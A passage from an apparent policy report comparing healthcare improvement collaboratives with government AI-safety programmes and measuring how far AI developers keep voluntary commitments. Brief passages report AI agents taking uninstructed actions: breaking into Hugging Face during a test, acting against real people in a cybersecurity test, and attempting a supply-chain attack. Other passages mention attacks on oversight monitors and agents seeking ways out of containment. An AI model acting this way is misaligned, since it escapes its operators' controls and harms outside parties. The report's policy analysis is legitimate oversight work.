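Rivalry was more of a problem in Stroke 90:10, a Breakthrough Series collaborative in north-west England. Its goal was for 24 hospitals to meet nine standards of stroke care 90% of the time by 2010. A controlled comparison found only a modest benefit, and results varied widely between hospitals. About a year after the programme ended, researchers began studying why. *How collaborative are quality improvement collaboratives* (Carter, Ozieranski and colleagues, 2014) reports their interviews with 32 staff from 11 of the hospitals and a group discussion with the organisers.

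Many people spoke warmly of the meetings, and simple ideas spread fast. When one team showed how it tracked each patient's care on a whiteboard, others did the same. But some teams took more than they gave. Interviewees accused one team of "keeping secrets" and "siphoning ideas" from the rest. Teams that were already doing well wondered what they would gain by helping weaker ones.

The hospitals had some reason to hold back, because the region was concentrating stroke care in fewer hospitals and several were bidding to become specialist centres. Average attendance at the main meetings was 88%, but hospitals sent only half of the monthly reports due, and one sent none.

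The shared results also caused trouble. One team had improved on all nine standards, but its managers noticed only that it was still in the bottom quarter. In Michigan, by contrast, rules restricted how anyone could use the comparisons.

Rivalry probably reduced the help strong teams gave more than it reduced the spread of simple ideas, much as it did among the companies in Nanchang. But the interviews took place after the disappointing results, when people had reason to look for someone to blame, and one of the researchers had helped run the collaborative.

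Collaboratives can avoid mistrust. *‘The objective was about not blaming one another’* reports 42 interviews with staff at two hospitals and four health centres in Ethiopia, who were used to being blamed at work and found the meetings refreshingly open. But few staff could attend, those who did rarely passed on what they had learned, and some of their colleagues resented the programme.

### What radiology teams kept

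Practices can also lapse because they take too much time. The American College of Radiology ran four collaboratives on screening and image quality. *Evaluation of four learning collaboratives for improving diagnostic excellence in radiology* reports interviews with 20 people within about three months of the end of their programme, and with 12 people from an earlier round about a year and a half after theirs ended.

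Most interviewees said that their sites now used data routinely when making decisions. But some did not intend to keep using the improvement tools as rigorously, because the work took too long. Half of the 40 sites that completed the programme had reached their goal by the end. None of the 11 working on lung cancer screening had, partly because changes took at least a year to show in the figures. These sites had to keep measuring after the programme ended to learn whether it had worked.

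ACR therefore invites teams that finish to join a continuing network, where they share their results and mentor new sites. The project templates on ACR's *Lung Cancer Screening Improvement Collaborative* page include a written plan for sustaining the gains.

### Successful sites and selective memories

The Dutch researchers chose ten hospitals that had done well and left out the 23 that had not. Finding a coordinator at every successful hospital is informative only if unsuccessful hospitals usually lack one. *Spread, scale-up and sustainment of patient safety practices in routine care* (Hartveit, Harthug and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation, because its 75 clinicians and managers were recruited from Norwegian wards that had sustained a safety practice. Some of these wards were counted as sustaining a practice that staff often did not follow. At six of the nine wards that used a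 system for spotting patients who were getting worse, staff typically checked patients as often as required no more than half of the time.

Interview accounts can also be wrong. Robert and colleagues were sometimes told that a practice was still in use, then found on the ward that it was not, and junior staff sometimes contradicted managers' accounts of how much they had been involved. Predictions are even weaker evidence. In *Qualitative Evaluation of a Quality Improvement Collaborative Implementation*, eight people from a Canadian stroke programme expected most or all of its changes to last, which shows little more than that they were confident.

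Asking people about events as they happen reduces errors of memory. *Unpacking the 'process of sustaining'* followed four improvement projects for three years and asked the teams every three months what threatened their work. Common answers included unstable staffing, timetables and changing priorities. These match what people elsewhere recalled years later, so the later accounts are probably not the result of faulty memory.

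### Conditions that recur

Six conditions for sustainment come up in several of these studies:

| Condition | Example | Programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone keeps measuring, and others look at the results | Surgical staff discuss their figures over lunch | Dutch surgery, Michigan, radiology, Productive Ward |
| A named person has time for the practice | A manager attends every meeting for six months | Dutch surgery, readmissions, Productive Ward |
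| Senior managers stay interested | Work stops when a new team arrives | Productive Ward, Stroke 90:10, radiology |
| New staff learn the practice | Each group of junior doctors gets the training | Dutch surgery, Productive Ward |
| The practice is part of records, equipment or layout | A checklist in every patient's file | Dutch surgery, readmissions, Productive Ward |
| Staff can adapt it to their work | Organisers change the size and timing of rounds | Readmissions, Productive Ward, Norway |

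Agreement between the studies is some evidence for their findings, especially since the programmes differed so much, but it comes partly from their similar methods. Researchers read the same earlier work, ask about the same subjects and often sort the answers with a standard checklist, as the Dutch and radiology teams did. The Indian textile plants dropped practices when managers left or directors were short of time, which is more independent evidence for two of the conditions.

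Other explanations appear only once. Radiology teams gave much of the credit to an exceptionally energetic leader, whom they called a cheerleader. The leader may well have helped them adopt the practices, but such a leader usually leaves when the convenor does. In one small English hospital, outside experts directly trained eight of the ten ward managers, and staff were still making similar changes a decade later. Training nearly all the managers is much harder in a large organisation.

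The evidence for Michigan's ban on using shared results for commercial advantage also comes from a single programme. Stroke 90:10 gives some indirect support, since strong teams there held back from sharing while their hospitals competed for status. A convenor could easily write such a ban into the membership terms, but it would only stop members from misusing what others share and could not make them share more.

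## What governments have set up for AI developers

Governments have tried most parts of a collaborative with AI developers, but in separate programmes. Each of the nine programmes below has at least one of a collaborative's four features (selected practices, help with adoption, shared measurement and an end date), but none has all four.

### One American centre, three names

Most of the American work comes from one centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. NIST writes technical standards and guidance, but it cannot punish an AI company for ignoring them.

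The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a turn away from regulation and gave the centre more work on national security. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal agencies, reports that an executive order had required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. NIST still used the old name at a workshop in May, and British officials were using the new one by 12 October.

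Britain's counterpart has changed its name only once, from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (AISI), in February 2025.

The centre continued to work with developers after its first renaming. Four months later, Anthropic and OpenAI reported that they were working with CAISI and AISI to test and strengthen their safeguards, as Whittaker describes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*. A company might still reasonably take a new name as a sign that the convenor's priorities could change again.

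### A consortium that writes guidance

In February 2024, NIST brought more than 200 organisations into a consortium to support the new institute. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta joined, along with universities, banks and civil-society groups. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST and lends its experts to groups on particular subjects. The consortium has changed its name along with the centre and is now the NIST SI (super intelligence) Consortium. According to ExecutiveGov, its Task Group 8 works on the capabilities of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) and on how to monitor and contain them.

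The consortium's members have the same role as the expert panel in a Breakthrough Series, but there are many more of them. They have not agreed to try the practices themselves, so a developer could spend a year advising NIST on how to contain agents without changing how it contains its own agents.

Taking part may still affect adoption. Companies that helped write guidance will understand it and may find it awkward to call it impractical. They also have a chance to remove whatever they find inconvenient. NIST could get some idea of which effect is stronger by comparing the practices of members and similar non-members a year after it publishes guidance.

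### Testing agreements as a kind of coaching

In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It also planned to do research with the companies and suggest safety improvements. The US institute and its UK counterpart published a joint evaluation of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November, and one of OpenAI's o1 in December.

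OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI's testers had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and had shown that a skilled attacker could use them to take control of that computer. OpenAI says it fixed both within one business day.

Under these agreements, an outside expert examines the company's own product and tells its staff what is wrong with it. This is quite close to the individual coaching that worked in the American trial of addiction clinics. Because the same expert works with several rival companies, the agreements could also help spread practices that are too sensitive to discuss in peer meetings.

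However, the agreements do not commit the companies to a common list of practices. Fixing a flaw makes one product safer, but it does not establish a practice such as having outsiders test every new agent before release. The testing is also meant to help governments. Whittaker notes that one of AISI's two stated purposes is to equip governments better, a task hospital coaches did not have. A government team with limited time might reasonably spend it learning what a model can do and leave the company to work out how to improve.

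AISI has made similar arrangements, expanding its research partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and beginning one with Microsoft in May 2026. In July 2026 it published early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier developers use to watch their AI systems.

The British agreements have shown that an outside party can interrupt a voluntary arrangement. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. AISI said in September 2026 that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he acknowledged that a country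 relying on someone else's technology cannot assume permanent access. An open-ended programme can therefore stop as suddenly as one with an end date, and its participants will have had less time to prepare.

### How ten incident practices came about

On 16 October 2026, NIST published ten voluntary practices together with the National Security Agency and CISA, the cybersecurity agency behind the Secure by Design pledge. Broadly, the agencies recommend that organisations that train or test AI agents restrict what the agents can reach, watch them closely, stop and investigate any that exceed their instructions, check that containment works before restarting, and report what happened.

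The idea goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, quotes the plan's recommendation to include AI incidents in public and private organisations' existing emergency response plans. NIST invited developers, service providers, incident responders, academics and officials to the workshop, and told them the outcomes would inform future guidelines. Members of Task Group 8 later gave feedback. The finished practices appeared five months after the workshop and 15 months after the plan.

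The focus narrowed from AI systems that fail and disrupt important services, in the Action Plan, to agents that act without instruction during training and testing, in the ten practices. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as saying that the main concern is advanced, not-yet-released agents with reduced safeguards. Events that summer probably explain the change. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says that attack set off the latest push for safety.

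A narrow subject suits a collaborative because every participant can work on the same problem. The practices less clearly meet IHI's other condition, that someone has already used them to get better results in everyday work. According to ExecutiveGov, they draw on established methods for handling cybersecurity incidents and on CAISSI's own experience of testing models securely. The cybersecurity methods have a long record against human attackers, but nobody has published comparable evidence for containing a capable agent that looks for ways out. For some of the ten practices, participants may therefore have to invent more than they copy.

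The agencies also began work on shared measurement by defining an "SI control incident" as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. An article in the National Law Review explains that an action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker tricked the agent into it. With common definitions, developers could avoid the mistake of the Partnership for Patients, in which each hospital network chose its own measures.

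Counting incidents would be a poor way to compare developers, because a company that monitors its agents more carefully will find more incidents. A convenor would do better to plant test incidents and record how many each developer catches, much as some companies send their staff fake phishing emails.

Developers can choose whether to share incident information with CAISSI and the National Security Agency, unless another law requires a report. Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that they can learn together. A collaborative depends on information sharing. The ten practices encourage companies to pass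 lessons on to the firms that supply or test their systems, but they are guidance and don't create a meeting where rivals compare what they have tried.

Legal pressure may determine whether developers adopt the practices without teaching or meetings. The *National Law Review* article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. One of its contributors belongs to a consortium task force, and law firms have an interest in telling clients that new guidance matters. If the prediction is right, though, insurers and courts would keep some pressure on developers even if CAISSI closed.

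### The White House Accord

Two and a half weeks before the practices appeared, on 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the text. Each company is to have four layers of control:

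1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that makes sure these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

This is a good topic by IHI's rules because these practices are well established in other industries and Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap among AI companies in risk governance.

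A company can also easily adopt these layers of oversight symbolically, since it can name a committee and hire an auditor in a few weeks. To tell whether the oversight is more than symbolic, outsiders would need to know how often the committee meets, what the auditor may examine, and whether anyone has ever delayed a release because of their findings. Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, although Trump called them "morally binding".

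*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could become the learning sessions that the other American programmes lack. Coverage from the week of the signing gives no date for the first meeting, and it is unclear whether the companies have held any or whether a government official will attend. If the companies meet alone, the arrangement will look more like an industry association, and competition law may limit what they can discuss.

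Economic theory suggests asking how likely a law would be if the companies did nothing. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse, so a federal law looked unlikely when the companies signed. They had other reasons to join, including the bad publicity from that summer's incidents and the chance to stand beside the president. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start".

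### Britain's list and Britain's plan

Britain published the earliest list of practices for frontier developers, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), on 27 October 2023, shortly before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November. The paper set out nine processes, including testing for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and letting outsiders report flaws. The government worked on it with companies, academics and civil society, and encouraged the leading companies to publish their own safety policies before the summit. The law firm Wiggin points out in its summary that many of the practices involve telling public authorities or other AI companies about risks and weaknesses.

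The UK government intended the paper to inform companies' safety policies and to help other people read them. It came out only five days before the summit, so it can have had little influence on the policies companies published for that occasion. It could influence later versions, but it came with no coaches or progress reports.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025). The nearest thing to a learning session was an invitation-only conference, for which AISI called for submissions in September 2024. Companies and researchers would work there on how to design frameworks and put them into effect. This closely resembles the later learning sessions of a Breakthrough Series, but a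 collaborative would then have collected the same figures from every company and brought the companies back together to compare results.

AISI returned to the subject on 12 October 2026 with *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which follows a promise by the prime minister that Britain would work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. AISI argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, especially now that some risks appear while a model is still in development. It sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need, and proposes to work with industry and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. It says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements".

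This plan covers the stage before a collaborative. If practices have fallen behind the technology, somebody has to develop new ones and show that they work before a convenor can spread them. The plan does deal sensibly with what happens afterwards, because a technical standard stays in force without a convenor, and customers or regulators can refer to it.

AISI would come to the job having had a security failure of its own. During one of its routine cybersecurity tests in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and described the security changes it had made on 1 October. It later published an investigation of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder reaches its targets through software they rely on. AISI was itself still working on the problem, which may make developers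 less willing to take its advice, or more willing to admit their own failures to it.

It also gives away software. Since April 2024 anyone has been able to use Inspect, its platform for testing AI models, and it has since added other tools. If every developer ran the same tests in Inspect, their results would be much easier to compare, but they would still have to agree on which tests to run and when.

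Government testers seem to be learning from one another in a more organised way than developers are. AISI (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul where a network of institutes from nine countries and the European Union compared tools, discussed the difficulty of testing AI agents and completed the network's first guidance on best practice.

### A king's principles

King Charles III launched the ten Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, having invited AI companies to Dumfries House in Scotland in September. The principles are not a British government programme, though they are easy to mistake for one. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended the launch reception, according to Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

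A charity organised the confidential discussions in which the Dumfries House Principles on AI were drafted. The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) says that the aim is not to prescribe a regulatory system, and it does not assign any government department to carry out the principles. The King lent the project his prestige as head of state, but he has no ministry to run it.

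The principles would not amount to a collaborative even if a ministry adopted them. They include the ideas that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly. A team at a developer could not put either idea into practice and track its progress within a week. Accounts also differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls them signatories, while Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) says that they helped with the drafting but that none formally signed. The same article reports that Burnham separately plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to seek a global agreement on AI by November 2027.

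### Europe's bridge to a law

Unlike the American programmes, the European Union's AI Pact began with companies knowing that a law was coming. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages over several years. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, wanted companies to start preparing before those duties applied.

The Pact had two parts. One was a network open to any interested organisation, for which the Commission ran workshops and collected examples of practice. The other was a set of voluntary pledges, which more than 100 companies had signed by September 2024, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta was not among the first signatories. Every signatory made three core pledges: to adopt a strategy for governing its use of AI, to identify which of its systems the Act was likely to treat as high-risk, and to teach its staff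 about AI. Companies could add others, such as labelling AI-generated images.

The Pact combined a short list of practices with some teaching and contact with peers, which makes it the closest of the nine programmes to a collaborative. But it had no common measurement. Each company chose how to fulfil its pledges and described its progress in its own terms, so a bank and a frontier developer could both claim to have taught their staff about AI and mean completely different things.

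Signing the Pact committed a company to little more than starting early on work the law would require anyway. The duty to teach staff about AI took effect in February 2025, about four months after the signing ceremony, and the first duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August. In the economists' models, firms join a voluntary programme to prevent a law, but in this case only the law's timing and details were in doubt.

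This makes the Pact's contribution almost impossible to measure, because a company that trained its staff in January 2025 may have done so because of the Pact or because of the deadline. The Commission tied the Pact's end to the Act's timetable rather than to a single closing date, so legal duties replace the pledges one at a time, and any delay to the Act lengthens the period the Pact has to cover.

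For frontier developers, the more relevant successor is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the regulator some other way that it complies.

### Singapore's few months of testing

Only Singapore's programme was set up for a fixed term and has since finished. In February 2025, the country's media and technology regulator launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot with the AI Verify Foundation, which the regulator had set up. They matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 firms that specialise in testing it. Each organisation's partner worked out how to test an application that was in use or close to it, such as a hospital's tool for summarising medical records. The organisers published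 the lessons in late May.

The participants found that they rarely had suitable test data ready and that standard tests often missed what mattered for a particular application. They learned to check an application's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, and to be careful when using one AI model to grade another's output.

This gave each organisation plenty of expert help, similar to the group and individual consulting in Colombia. But the organisers wanted to discover what good testing looked like, not spread a practice they had already chosen. They therefore let each pair design its own tests, which meant the results could not be combined. The participants also used AI models that other companies had trained, so the pilot provides little evidence about how a frontier developer would respond.

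The end of the pilot also did not show whether organisations would keep testing without support. In July 2025, less than two months after the pilot's report, the same two bodies opened a successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which offers similar help to new applications. The sandbox was probably good for organisations that wanted to test their applications, but someone would still have to ask the original 17 whether they tested the next version of their application, and who paid, to learn whether the testing lasted.

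### The same questions for every company

The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. The code lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks throughout a system's life and investing in security. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that collects comparable statistics from its members, then designed a way for developers to report on their practices. It tested a draft in 2024, launched the final version in February 2025 and published the first reports that April.

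Every participating company answers the same questionnaire, on subjects such as how it identifies risks, how it protects its systems and who is responsible for safety. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages companies to update them each year. About 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, took part in the first round.

This programme comes closer to shared measurement than any other here, but it mostly collects prose that companies write about themselves. A reader can learn that two developers test for misuse, but not which one tests more or whether either has improved. A convenor could make the reports much more useful by adding a few questions with numerical answers, such as what share of last year's new models an outside organisation tested before release.

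The questionnaire does not depend on any particular programme, a strength that most collaboratives lack. If companies keep answering it, it might help researchers study AI developers as the public emissions reports helped them study 33/50. However, the American plants had to report their emissions, while AI companies are free to stop answering, and those with bad news have the most reason to.

### Measured against the four features

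The table compares the nine programmes.

| Programme | Convenor | Participants | Practices chosen | Help with adoption | Shared measurement | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST consortium (2024) | NIST | Over 200 organisations at launch | None; members advise on guidance | Contact with other experts | None known | None known |
| US testing agreements (2024) | CAISI, now CAISSI | OpenAI and Anthropic first | No common list | Expert testing and advice, company by company | Some joint test results | None known |
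| Incident practices (2026) | NIST, NSA and CISA | Anyone who trains or tests agents | Ten | Written guidance | Common definitions, voluntary reports | None known |
| White House Accord (2026) | White House | Six companies | Four layers of control | Meetings promised | None announced | None known |
| UK list (2023) | UK government | Frontier developers | Nine processes | Written guidance | None | Single publication |
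| UK best-practice plan (2026) | AISI | Developers and others | In development | Joint work planned | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| EU AI Pact (2024) | European Commission | Over 100 companies at first | Three core pledges, others optional | Workshops and examples | Each company's own account | Tied to the AI Act |
| Singapore pilot (2025) | Regulator and AI Verify Foundation | 17 users of AI, 16 testing firms | None; each pair chose its tests | A specialist tester for each | None | May 2025 |
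| G7 reporting framework (2025) | OECD | About 20 organisations at first | Code with 11 actions | Very little | Common questionnaire | None |

Governments have found it easiest to choose which practices to recommend. A small team can write a list in a few months, and a company that dislikes it can ignore it. Helping companies adopt a practice takes skilled staff for as long as the work lasts, and measuring all companies the same way means persuading competitors to accept a comparison in which some of them will do badly.

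The programmes that offer the most practical help have no common list of practices, so nobody has yet combined coaching with a practice that every developer is trying to adopt. The United States could do so fairly cheaply, because CAISSI already tests models for some of the companies that signed the accord, the accord provides for regular meetings, and the October practices come with common definitions. A collaborative could choose two or three of the ten October practices, such as checking that monitors work before agents restart, and have CAISSI's testers help each company adopt them over a fixed period.

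A convenor that wanted to do this would need to collect its baseline soon. Developers may already be adopting some of the ten practices because of the summer's incidents, their insurers or the accord itself, so each month of delay would make it harder to tell what a collaborative had added.

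## What AI developers have adopted and kept

No government programme has measured adoption by AI developers the way a collaborative would, so most of the evidence comes from outside researchers who read what the companies publish. They have studied the commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, the safety frameworks promised in Seoul in 2024, and the first reports to the G7.

### Eight promises to the White House

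In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well all 16 had kept their commitments.

Many of the commitments were vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

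The average company earned 53% of the points. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses) | 35% |
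| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for the commitment on model weights, scoring the software company Palantir at zero in one place and giving it full points in another. This is the worst-kept commitment by either figure.

The score for the best-kept commitment, marking AI-generated audio and images, is inflated because half of the companies made no models that produce either and still received full points. The average score across the other seven commitments is about 47%.

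The low score for model weights fits Rogers's theory that practices spread slowly when outsiders cannot see them. But the score counts nondisclosure as failure, and a company might protect its weights well without disclosing how, to avoid helping thieves.

A company that offers rewards for flaw reports wants people to know, so silence about rewards is stronger evidence that a company doesn't offer them. Eight of the 16 companies earned no points for this practice. That is a poor result for something that is easy to see and to try on a small scale, although paying rewards costs more than opening an address for reports.

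Some scores may be too generous, because Wang and colleagues gave credit for useful steps even when a company also did something that undermined them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues did not accept every claim, however. Salesforce sought credit for its existing rewards programme but got no point because it did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

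Two of the indicators depended directly on government-run programmes. All 16 companies earned a point for joining a forum on safety standards because they belonged to the NIST consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through testing agreements that required much more of a company than consortium membership did.

### Did the early signers try harder?

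The seven companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the two-month head start cannot explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments already suited the first group's business better.

This resembles the finding that early joiners of environmental programmes cooperate more substantively than latecomers. But six of the seven early signers were also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, and averaged 74%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the later group. It had lost most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, so it may be a special case. Still, the gap between early and later signers could easily reflect the companies' size, resources or Forum membership, and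 have little to do with when they signed.

### When the sponsor left office

President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI soon after taking office on 20 January 2025, but nobody formally cancelled the companies' commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

The study cannot show what happens when a convenor leaves, because Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, 20 days before the change of government. Their scores measure adoption at the end of the sponsor's time in office, like figures from the last day of a collaborative, so a company could have dropped half of its practices in 2025 without affecting its score.

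There is also no baseline from before the commitments. The researchers' automated search went back to the start of 2023, so the scores may include work that companies did before they signed, and a company could have earned most of its points without changing its practices.

The testing agreements survived the change of government, but the new administration had kept the centre open. This shows that a practice can survive a change of sponsor, but it is little evidence of what would happen without a sponsor.

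Wang and colleagues released all 480 scores and the evidence for them, so researchers could still do the follow-up by applying the same 30 indicators to the companies' current documents. If adoption has held up, it will be harder to determine why, because California and the European Union have since introduced rules on some of the same subjects.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty companies

The 16 companies that promised safety frameworks at the Seoul summit were supposed to publish them before the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Companies were to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what they would do if a model reached one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks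 below the thresholds.

Only four companies had a framework in September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). In December 2025, METR counted frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had promised one. Some companies were late. xAI had only a draft by the deadline, and NVIDIA was not among the 11 companies on an earlier version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

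The later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices. All five companies that Stelling and colleagues class as frontier developers had published a framework.

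At most nine of the 12 frameworks can be due to the Seoul promise. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, using an idea that METR had introduced that year, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the summit. Some of the other nine companies might have followed these three even without the promise.

The companies also promised more than publishing a framework. METR found thresholds for dangerous capabilities in only nine of the 12 frameworks. It listed nine companies with conditions for halting the release of a model and eight with conditions for halting its development. Only six were on both lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. By that stricter test, 30% of the signatories had put the central promise into their own policies.

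Developers don't always follow through on clear written commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results), although it had committed to sharing such results.

The scores also depend heavily on what researchers count. Stelling and colleagues, who assess only frameworks, give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. They note that AI Lab Watch, which also considers factors such as published safety research, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. A convenor that wanted to track progress would have to use one method from start to finish.

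### What companies told the G7

The OECD published the first 19 organisations' answers to the G7 questionnaire on safety practices in May 2025. Five more organisations had reported by late November, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). This Brookings study drew on all 24 reports, interviews and a survey of 110 people.

The reports are hard to compare. They range from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, one focused on particular models, and ten mixed the two. Most did not clearly separate current practices from planned ones. They described their red-teaming and safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates.

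Many of the questions asked whether an organisation did something, but not how. Bogen and colleagues also found that some of the leading developers relied on links to documents they had already published, even though they had the staff to answer in detail. The text at those links may be different a year later.

The OECD's own analysis of the first cycle is more positive. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to test and reduce risks, and that larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. But it found limited use of watermarks and other technical means of tracing AI-generated content outside some large firms. The White House scores alone would suggest that nearly every company had adopted these tools. The two probably differ partly because companies with nothing to mark still received points, and partly because the G7 reports cover a wider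 range of organisations.

Reporting can still change what a company does. Organisations told Bogen and colleagues that writing the report helped them find gaps and assign responsibilities, though this evidence is self-reported. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design the framework submitted a report, so companies that advise on a practice evidently don't always adopt it.

One reporting cycle cannot show whether companies kept their practices. Two useful first measures would be how many of the original 19 organisations send an updated report, and whether they report having carried out the practices they had previously described as plans.

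### What staff say about their work

Researchers have mostly studied what happens inside companies by asking the people who work there. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. The studies cover fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety, and many of the companies studied do not train frontier models.

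The review reports that staff have become more aware of responsible AI, that companies have made the work more professional and routine, and that more companies use toolkits and guidelines. But many staff still lack training and support from their organisations, and the tools often don't fit their products or the way they work. A company can therefore adopt a toolkit that its engineers find hard to use, which is one way symbolic adoption happens.

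Most of this evidence is what people told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants each. Three studies used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people while they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. Few of these studies could have detected that staff no longer used a practice they described, as ward visits did in the study of Productive Ward.

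The research also provides little evidence on whether companies keep up the practices they adopt. Staff in 2024 described more routine work than staff in 2019, but the two groups were mostly different people at different companies. Deng and colleagues call for studies that follow organisations over time. They also recommend that policymakers use the prospect of regulation to encourage companies to build their capacity for this work, much as economic theory would suggest.

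### Rewritten promises

Anyone can compare a developer's revised safety framework with the earlier version, which gives some evidence of whether the developer has dropped any practices. Stelling and colleagues tracked two companies that revised their frameworks in 2025 and found that both had weakened some commitments without clearly explaining why.

| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
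| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | It would update its safety cases | It may update them "if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | Example of a dangerous speed-up in AI research: twice the 2020–2024 rate | A substantial speed-up from "historical rates" |
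| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |

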